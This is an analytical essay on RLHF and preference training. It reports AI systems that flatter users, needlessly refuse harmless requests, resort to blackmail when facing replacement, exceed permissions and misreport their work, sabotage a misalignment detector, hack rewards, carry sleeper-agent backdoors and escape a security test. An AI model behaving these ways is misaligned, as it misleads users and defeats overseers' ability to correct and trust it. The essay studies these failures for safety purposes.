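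The workers clearly preferred the trained models to the starting model, which had learned only to behave as if its prompt contained many good examples. Retraining roughly every week on fresh comparisons helped further. Bai and colleagues trained two models on about 44,000 comparisons each to check that this improvement didn't come only from having more data, and workers preferred the one whose data included replies from later models. Workers also preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers warn that this may not represent performance on real tasks.

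All of these results measure what crowdworkers preferred while reading. At one stage, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data, and workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. The instructions told workers that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. A dead link makes an answer look better researched, and the user finds out that it's dead only by clicking.

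The helpfulness and harmlessness data conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which reply was less harmful, and vice versa. Training on a mixture largely solved this, especially for large models. Giving harmlessness ten times its normal weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest reward model and by 1.5% in the largest. Some early policies still became useless on sensitive subjects, recommending therapy or other professional help whenever users expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed it by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

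The effect of preference training on other abilities depended on model size. Small models got worse at standard language tests, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on all of them except a trivia test. Large models already trained on code also became better at programming, although the comparisons contained almost no code. These gains were modest, and giving the code model a good prompt without preference training worked slightly better. The results fit the elicitation account and suggest that preference training doesn't have to lower test scores as it did for InstructGPT.

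### Longer answers

Anthropic's description of helpfulness includes concision, but raters often reward length, as they did with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. A long answer covers more points and looks as if more work went into it. A rater can skim it, but a user who needs the information has to read it. At 250 words a minute, a 400-word answer takes a minute longer to read than a 150-word one.

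As with agreement, training can turn raters' slight preference for longer answers into a strong one in the model. If raters pick the longer of two equally useful answers 55% of the time, the exponential formula raises the longer answer's share from 50% to 88% at beta = 10.

Researchers can check how much of a model's popularity comes from length by comparing answers of similar length. Raters still preferred the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' model to the human ones after a correction for length, so preference training had improved more than their length. But developers can't use this correction to decide how long an answer should be, because extra length is sometimes useful, as the sentence about ibuprofen was for the patient on warfarin.

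### Less variety

Reinforcement learning typically narrows what a model says. Bai and colleagues noticed this when they tried to test for gender bias by having models finish sentences such as "The CEO was a". The trained models were less than a tenth as likely as the others to use a gendered word, so the researchers had too few cases to measure.

Narrowing a model's range of answers may do no harm when a question has one right answer, but it matters more when many people ask for a wedding speech and get nearly the same one. A 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), found that help from AI could raise readers' ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike. Ordinary comparisons can't detect this loss, because a rater sees two speeches for one wedding and none of the similar speeches other couples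 got.

One explanation, which Zhang and others proposed in 2025 (not the Zhang of *Diverging Preferences*), is that raters prefer familiar text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this typicality bias. When answers were matched on correctness, annotators still tended to favour the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability.

The exponential formula shows what such a taste would do. Suppose the reward for an answer is its quality plus c times the logarithm of its base probability, where c measures how much raters like familiar text. Then

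new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + c × beta) × exp(beta × quality)

If c is zero, answers of equal quality keep their original proportions however strong the training is. If c is positive, the most common answers gain probability and the rarest lose it. Take three equally good jokes with base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and let c be 0.5. At beta = 2, the exponent is 2, so the most common joke rises to 66% and the rarest falls to 11%. At beta = 8, the exponent is 5, and they reach 92% and 1%. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't prevent this, because the reward model would only learn the raters' taste more accurately.

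It is less clear how much of the sameness in finished chatbots comes from this. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models prompted to choose evenly between options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the odds in favour of one option were over a million to one (a lead of more than 14 on a natural-log scale). Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities, to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. But the paper traces the problem to instruction post-training in general, which includes more than preference data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning alone can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

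Users can get some of the variety back. In a technique called verbalized sampling, a user might ask for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draw one at random. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as, or worse than, asking for many answers at once. On a set of simple questions, asking for up to 50 answers reached 89% coverage with a small Llama model and 90% with GPT-4o, while the original verbalized sampling prompt reached 79% and 69%. Much of the variety is evidently still in the model, but someone who asks for a single answer won't see it.

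### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a developer withdrawing a product that users liked is an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had already released five major updates that changed the model's personality and helpfulness when it rolled out this one on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

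ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

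For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer still leads by 0.2 points (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1). At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. Only the weights have changed, so a developer who checked each signal separately would have found nothing new.

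OpenAI had three chances to catch the problem before the launch. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they had not been asked to look for sycophancy and several were more concerned about tone. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

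The user trial could hardly have caught the fault, because it mostly measured the same immediate approval that the new training signal rewarded. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a model that had learned to please people in the moment would do well on these too.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model reads before every conversation), and on Monday it began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead, and to let users choose between several default personalities.

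In the second post, OpenAI promised to change how it approves releases. It would add tests for sycophancy to the process, and problems with personality or honesty could block a launch even when user trials looked good. OpenAI also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

The episode is incomplete evidence about preference training. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so the signal is a plausible cause, but the published evidence doesn't isolate its effect. The failure of the user trial is much better established, and it is stronger evidence against the idea that a developer can measure helpfulness by asking people what they like.

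### What flattering advice does to people

*Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of the slogan, describes sycophancy as possibly an "artefact of helpfulness taken to the extreme". That is true of helpfulness in the second sense. Whether flattery also harms people is a separate question, and OpenAI published no data on it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often chatbots side with their users and how this affects the users' judgement.

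The researchers first gave 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta three sets of prompts. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do about 87% of the time, compared with 39% for human advisers. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) describes one example, in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a branch in a park that had no bins. Forum members blamed the poster, while a chatbot called it perfectly reasonable. The third set was 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, and the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

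The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to be the average of gaps of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points on three sets, with the human rate taken as zero for the last two. On requests for general advice, the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did. But the rates for general advice and harmful acts count only answers that took a clear side, and most didn't. The median model took a side on 885 of the 3,027 requests for general advice.

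The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four forum disputes, again cases where the community had blamed the poster, and read advice that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour.

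| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who got flattering advice with those who got critical advice. The effects in the live chat were smaller, about 1 point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who got critical advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got flattering advice.

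Yet people rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the source more and were more willing to go back to it with similar problems. If they had been raters, a developer would have trained the model on their approval. Many described the flattering model as objective or fair. Lee told the Associated Press that a more neutral delivery "made no difference" (carried by ScienceAlert as *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*). When people were told that the advice came from an AI system, they thought less of it than of advice supposedly from a human, but it influenced them as much.

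These experiments are good evidence that people can prefer advice that makes their judgement worse, at least for the imagined disputes, where outsiders had agreed on who was to blame. The live chats are harder to interpret because nobody established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, without a neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral answers as approval. Criticism may therefore have produced some of the difference. The researchers asked about intentions right after the advice and didn't check later whether anyone had made up.

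The study also tested finished products without comparing models before and after preference training, so it can't show how much of the flattery came from that training. It does support a premise of the case against relying on users' approval, which is that approval can rise while benefit falls, even on an ordinary subject and among people with no particular vulnerability.

### Conversations that drift into delusion

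A single flattering answer may do limited harm, but some people talk to a chatbot for weeks. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) cite a support group's count of almost 300 cases in which long conversations left people certain of outlandish beliefs. In one, an accountant came to think he was trapped in a false universe. They use a simulation to test whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

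A user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round, she voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she voiced, inventing evidence if it has to. She assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief by the rules of probability, so each report multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more reports for the false claim than for the true one, she is 99% sure of the false claim, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral.

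The study simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, users very rarely became certain of the false claim. This was significantly more common when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and it happened to half of the users when all of them were. A chatbot that invented evidence at random also misled users, but less often, because its inventions did not follow the user's opinion.

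Banning invention reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the chatbot may report only true evidence but always picks the more agreeable of two pieces. When the user voices the false opinion, at least one piece supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). When she voices the true one, the chatbot reports evidence for the false claim only when both pieces support it, which happens 16% of the time. If her belief in the false claim is q, the chance that the next report supports it is 0.16 + 0.48q. At q = 0.5 this is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But if q rises by chance above about 71%, the next report is more likely than not to support the false claim, and on average true evidence strengthens her false belief. Chandra and colleagues found that warning users about sycophancy also lowered the risk but didn't eliminate it.

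Given the model's assumptions, this proves that a user needn't be foolish or ill to be misled in this way. It can't show how often real conversations go wrong. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot, while real users can ask a friend or read a newspaper. The paper also relies on earlier work for the claim that preference training produces sycophancy, and doesn't test it.

Records of real conversations are consistent with the mechanism. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, for instance by calling an idea multibillion-dollar intellectual property. The chatbots also sometimes dismissed evidence against users' beliefs. The logs came from people whose conversations had gone badly, so the figure doesn't apply to users in general. *Characterizing the spiral* also reports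 that endorsing a delusion is correlated with longer conversations. Either could cause the other, but a developer who counted time spent as a sign of helpfulness would be rewarding these conversations.

### Asking users later

If users prefer an answer, it is often safe to infer that it helps them. Someone who wants a menu translated or a table reformatted can see most of the benefit at once. The inference is unsafe when the benefit comes later, or when the answer changes the standard by which the user judges it. The message to the brother has both problems, because its effects depend on how he takes it, and a chatbot that tells the woman she was right also makes her more likely to think the advice was good.

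Defenders of preference training can reply that developers ask users for their preferences too soon. If a user would say a month later that she wished the chatbot had talked her out of a decision, that is a preference too, and developers could train on it. OpenAI's plan to give weight to long-term satisfaction takes this approach, and Cheng and colleagues likewise urge developers to optimise for long-term social outcomes.

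Delayed judgements are harder to use, however. After a month, the effect of one message of advice on a quarrel between siblings is small compared with everything else that affects it. In a standard statistical test, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 64 people in each of two groups. If the delay shrinks the difference to a twentieth of a standard deviation, it takes about 6,400 in each. A company with 500 million weekly users, the number OpenAI gave for ChatGPT in 2025, can manage that when comparing two versions of a chatbot, but not for every answer the model writes during training. Long-term judgements therefore look more practical as a test before launch, the stage at which OpenAI's process failed.

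They may also be biased. A user persuaded by flattery could be just as satisfied a month later, even if she hasn't spoken to her brother since. The simulated users who ended up 99% sure of a falsehood would presumably have recommended the chatbot to others. Return visits are an even worse measure, because participants in Cheng's experiments were more willing to return to the model that flattered them. Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist who wasn't involved in that research, told KIOS that the feedback loop resembles the one in social media.

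Developers could instead ask people other than the user to compare responses. The forum's members had no stake in the disputes they judged, and they recognised bad behaviour that the models excused. Training on outsiders' comparisons would still be preference training, but the preferences would reflect what a disinterested person thinks of the advice rather than how it feels to receive it. However, outsiders know less about the user's life and may hold different values. The woman asked for a message, not a judgment, and she may know things about her brother that no rater does.

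## Whether preference training makes models safer

People call an AI model safe in at least three senses. It may give no harmful answers, such as directions for making a weapon. It may stay within its instructions when it acts, for example by asking before it deletes files. Or it may have no dangerous aims, so that it wouldn't work against people even if it had a good chance of succeeding.

A hospital might use an AI agent to prepare repeat prescriptions. The agent avoids giving harmful answers if it refuses to tell a visitor how to poison a patient. It stays within its instructions if a doctor asks it to draft a new warfarin dose and it does so without sending the draft to the pharmacy. It has no dangerous aims if it wouldn't falsify records to stop the hospital from replacing it. An agent could refuse every request for help with poisoning and still send prescriptions that nobody had approved.

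Researchers need different evidence to judge a model's answers, its actions as an agent, and its aims. They can read answers one at a time, but they need a record of what an agent did to find out whether it kept to its instructions. They have to infer aims from behaviour, and a model that misbehaves only when it can get away with it would pass most tests. This is the catastrophe problem from the original safety case. Raters have mostly compared single answers, so preference training probably does best at preventing harmful answers.

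### Harmful answers and needless refusals

Early results were modest. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for a respectful answer. The difference disappeared without that request, and InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for something toxic. OpenAI had told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, so the model mainly learned to follow instructions, including harmful ones.

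A developer who wants fewer harmful answers therefore has to collect comparisons about harm, as Anthropic did with the crowdworkers who tried to provoke its models. This can work very well in conversation. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an Anthropic study from November 2025, RLHF reduced misbehaviour on chat-like tests to zero in a model that had earlier learned to misbehave.

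Preference training can also make models refuse harmless requests. Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, explains how. Developers collect prompts that look innocent but are meant to draw out something harmful (Anthropic's collection alone has nearly 39,000 attacks) and train the model to refuse them. The model then also refuses innocent prompts that resemble the disguised ones. This part of Hryszko's argument describes ordinary generalisation, though the wider theory, which compares chatbots to the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is speculative. The explanation also fits the behaviour of Anthropic's early models, which recommended therapy to anyone who sounded unhappy. Casper and colleagues note that raters who have to choose text that satisfies certain constraints may come to prefer evasive answers, which can add to the problem.

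Even a low rate of mistaken refusals affects many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. If a model refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, it refuses 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so about 91% of its refusals are mistaken.

Needless refusals can also be dangerous. A patient on warfarin might ask how much ibuprofen would be harmful, and a poisoner might ask the same question. If the chatbot refuses, the patient isn't warned that taking the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. A test that counts only harmful answers would record the refusal as a success.

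### How firmly refusals hold

The exponential formula suggests why a model can refuse reliably in tests and still be able to give the harmful answer. Suppose a starting model is equally likely to answer a dangerous question or refuse it, and raters prefer the refusal 99% of the time. The reward gap is then about 4.6. Training divides the odds of a harmful answer by exp(beta × 4.6), where a larger beta means a stronger push towards high reward. At beta = 2, the odds fall to about 1 to 9,800. The model still has whatever knowledge it would have used to answer. If unusual wording or further training multiplies those odds by 1,000, the model gives the harmful answer about 9% of the time.

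Models trained with RLHF were known to be vulnerable to unusual wording by 2023. Casper and colleagues wrote that year that RLHF had not made models robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's limits. Refusals may still stop casual misuse, but they give much less protection against someone who keeps trying.

Further training can also undo good behaviour without anyone intending it. OpenAI's GPT-4o had been through preference training, but after researchers fine-tuned it on code with undisclosed security flaws, it gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code. When the prompt resembled a coding task, the figure was about 65%. Models trained on this kind of data gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis, though the new training data contained neither. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

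Dubiński and colleagues repaired most of the damage in such a model by fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. On the usual test questions, misaligned answers fell to almost zero. They came back when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python code, but at a rate of only 0.41%.

Mixing the two kinds of data from the start worked less well. With 20% insecure code and 80% good conversation, GPT-4o looked aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when given the coding prompt. Both experiments trained on example answers instead of comparisons, so they are evidence about chat-style safety training in general.

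Casper and colleagues warn that a malicious rater could use preference data to teach a model to misbehave in response to a particular phrase, by preferring harmful behaviour whenever that phrase appears. They consider it unclear how practical such an attack would be.

### A model that learned to cheat

The 2025 Anthropic study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* provides the best evidence on how safety training carries over from conversation to action. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward without doing the task. For example, it might write a program that quits before any tests run, so the checker records no failures.

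Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic started with a pretrained model and told it about such tricks, either through hints in the prompt or through invented documents added to its training text. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the tricks worked, taken from Anthropic's real training process. Automatic tests supplied the reward, so human preferences played no part at this stage. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes both the prompt and document versions.

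The model learned to cheat, as expected. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it also started to cooperate with imaginary bad actors and fake compliance with safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. In one sample, when asked about its goals, the model wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, then settled on a "plausible lie" about wanting to help people.

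The weakened tool is direct evidence that the model didn't stay within its instructions. The reasoning sample is weaker evidence about its aims, because a model trained on a lot of fiction about rogue AI could write such a passage without pursuing that goal consistently across situations.

Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training, using RLHF on chat-like prompts. The model then behaved well in conversation, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some agentic tests, in which it had to carry out a task. At that level, a model that had misbehaved in 40% of runs would still misbehave in 28%. Training on one kind of prompt can improve behaviour on another because the same weights handle both, but here too little of the improvement in conversation transferred to agentic tasks.

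Anthropic reported three remedies that worked, including preventing the reward hacking and doing more RLHF with a wider variety of safety training. The success of the broader training suggests that much of the original failure came from training on too narrow a range of situations. A developer can correct this, but someone then has to judge long records of an agent's work. Casper and colleagues had already pointed out that feedback on long conversations costs more, which tends to make RLHF less effective for such conversations.

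The last remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that reward hacking is acceptable. In Anthropic's experiments, the model still cheated, but its wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating made the misalignment much worse. Anthropic's explanation is that pretraining links cheating to other kinds of bad behaviour, so rewarding a model for cheating against orders strengthens them all, while rewarding it for permitted cheating doesn't. Anthropic says it uses the technique to train Claude.

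In this study, then, preference training only partly fixed a fault that a different kind of training had caused. Today's models go through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, training on automatic checks and training on human or AI preferences, so a finished product's failures don't show the effect of preference training alone.

Tests before Hryszko's experiment put 16 leading models in simulated companies that were about to replace them, and some resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Hryszko blames RLHF, which he says teaches models both to please users and to suspect them. In 3,000 trials with four models, he changed only how the system prompt described the relationship between the model and people, and coercive outputs from Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 41.5% to 19.0%. This shows that wording matters in such situations, but it can't show that RLHF was responsible, because he varied the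 prompts and not the training.

### Repeating the experiment on open models

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment on four open models. All four learned to cheat at most settings when the prompt described the tricks, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. It was highest in small models that had learned about the tricks from invented documents. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests. The rate was 2.5% on simple chat questions and 65% in a simulated trading firm, where the model could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. In a second run with the same set-up, the rate on the trading test was 39%.

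That gap between conversation and action appeared without any RLHF, so chat-style safety training can't be its only cause. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, changed very little in the version with hints. OpenAI's earlier post-training may have protected it, but its much larger size and different design could also explain the result.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result from a single model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. The runs that learned to cheat became more misaligned, and inoculation prompting reduced their misalignment to about the level of runs that never learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in Golechha and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because there was less misalignment to remove.

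Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model advance permission to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking when questioned, and kept to this view in debates and under prompts designed to shake it. Yet once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

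This matters for preference training because raters also mostly see what a model says. The experiment covered one model and one set of tasks, and used documents instead of comparisons. But it is a clear case in which a model's stated views did not indicate how it would behave after further training.

### Bad behaviour that appears only on cue

In 2024, before any of these experiments, Evan Hubinger and others had trained the models in *Sleeper Agents* to behave badly when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt and normally otherwise. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, the bad behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against it. The study showed that safety training can fail to remove a hidden fault, but it couldn't show how often such faults arise in ordinary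 training, because the researchers had planted this one themselves.

Later work has partly filled that gap. The Anthropic study found context-dependent behaviour in a model that nobody had trained to behave differently on cue. Dubiński and colleagues found that models can pick up triggers by accident from the form of their training data. In a 2026 study of models that switched language on cue, Lasnier and others found that the trigger worked largely through the same internal components that normally handle the choice of language. This may help explain why triggers are hard to remove, since there was no separate part to take out.

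Inoculation prompting can create a trigger for misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that described this as its job. When another model had written the training answers, repeating the prompt later led to misaligned answers on unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% in the basic version and 3.1% when the training data included step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's model trained on its own outputs and reasoned throughout, which may explain why inoculation worked so well there. But Anthropic tested the model without the inoculation prompt, so its headline figure doesn't measure how the model behaves when it sees similar wording again.

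Anthropic also reports that it is hard to predict which prompts will inoculate best, and that in some cases the benefit shrinks with more passes through the training data.

### What OpenAI said in 2026

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of how the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done during a task, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. These faults concern staying within instructions and don't show that the model had dangerous aims, although misreporting its actions would make such aims harder to detect.

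Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is complete. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying there is always "a trade-off" with safety and alignment.

A reward could push a model in this direction. Suppose a finished task earns 1 point, stopping to ask earns 0.4, and the grader subtracts 2 points whenever it notices that the agent exceeded its permission. Continuing without permission then earns more on average than asking if the grader notices less than 30% of the time. A person who sees only the finished work, or an automatic check that tests only the result, may notice far less often than that. OpenAI hadn't found the cause when it cancelled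 the release, so nobody outside the company can say whether preference data contributed. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI will reuse the base model and apply reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour.

On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training. It had reason to do so after its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The guidelines ask developers to work towards a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Safety cases are also used for aircraft and nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring.

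For alignment training, OpenAI recommends cleaning the training tasks so that models don't earn rewards for cheating, and penalising attempts to cheat. Anthropic found that forbidding cheating made things worse, but in its experiment the model cheated anyway and still got the reward. If a grader detects the cheating and withholds the reward, OpenAI's approach is closer to preventing reward hacking, which worked, though it fails in the cases the grader misses.

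Containment means keeping models in secure test environments, which developers should attack to find weaknesses. Monitoring includes live alerts that can pause a run, and records that nobody can alter. OpenAI also says that automated graders shouldn't be given a model's step-by-step reasoning. If training rewarded reasoning that looks good, a model could learn to leave out the parts that a monitor needs. Even without such a reward, reasoning can become less informative. Golechha and colleagues found that, in one Olmo model, a stronger KL penalty more often led to reasoning that didn't match the cheating that followed.

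The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI called the safety case an "aspirational north star". In November, OpenAI extended the approach to internal use and public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company trains its frontier models without live internet access because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, says that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around a network restriction on 20 September. GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

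OpenAI found faults in GPT-6.1 Astra that training had not removed, and it now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. This is the company's own description of its precautions, but it is still useful evidence of how far a leading developer trusts its training.

### Whether approval is enough of a standard

Some critics think developers who train on ratings have too narrow an idea of safety. Casper and colleagues point out that a reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is good for them. Some of the difference arises because people can't always spot mistakes. In one study they cite, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. In another, people overlooked security flaws that AI assistants had introduced into their code. Paying for more careful raters would help with inattention,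 but Casper and colleagues regard the difficulty of judging very hard work as a fundamental limit that developers can't overcome within RLHF.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues go further in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, their 2025 critique of Anthropic's slogan. They argue that ratings capture too little of human ethics, and that safety depends on how institutions, working procedures and technology fit together. In the hospital, a wrong warfarin dose is less dangerous if a pharmacist checks every change and the patient knows whom to call, but comparing two answers doesn't measure whether the hospital employs enough pharmacists.

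Ratings also tend to leave out people who are neither raters nor users. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI's agents earned their rewards. A developer can write rules to protect outsiders or ask raters to consider them, but the outsiders don't get to object.

Defenders of RLHF usually reply that it was never meant to make models safe on its own. Its early developers saw it as a component of stronger schemes, and Casper and colleagues themselves recommend combining it with other safeguards so that a single failure isn't enough to cause harm. This answers the charge that RLHF is useless because it is incomplete, but it doesn't support a company's claim that a polite chatbot proves its agents are safe.

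The reply also assumes that the layers fail in different cases. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss only one in a thousand, but if they all miss the same actions, together they still miss one in ten. An AI monitor trained on the same ratings as the agent it watches may make the same mistakes, whereas a network that blocks internet access doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the agent's behaviour.

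How much a developer needs from each layer changes over a model's life. OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. After release, an agent may be working on a customer's computer, where containment offers less protection, so safety depends more on alignment and system-level controls. It then matters most whether training has taught the agent to stay within its instructions, and conversational tests provide little evidence of this.

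## Whether developing the method did more good than harm

RLHF could work well and still have been a mistake to develop early, if it sped up the arrival of dangerous AI more than it helped people prepare. What researchers learned from developing it could also have justified the work, even if RLHF disappoints as a safety measure. Judging whether it did more good than harm requires knowing what would have happened if the safety researchers who built RLHF between 2017 and 2020 had worked on something else. Nobody knows this, so both sides rely heavily on guesses.

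Defenders of RLHF say stronger oversight schemes needed working human feedback to build on. Critics reply that it sped up AI development, hid faults in models, made models more dangerous than other methods would have, and let companies count product work as safety research.

### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By January it had about 100 million monthly users, according to analysts at the bank UBS, who couldn't recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of this debate took place, argued that RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had drawn about $10 billion in extra investment into AI, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

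Christiano thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had almost the same effect. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users and made it easy to try. The public also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and he expected people to find out soon anyway, by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison of RLHF with imitation. The older, text-davinci-002, was trained to imitate examples, including model outputs that reviewers had rated highly, while text-davinci-003, released just before ChatGPT, was trained with RLHF. Christiano thought side-by-side tests showed a real but modest difference. But one user who had run small Turing tests on the older model found it unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. The two davinci models may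 also have differed in their other training data. And because human ratings helped select the older model's examples, the comparison can't show what would have happened without any human judgement.

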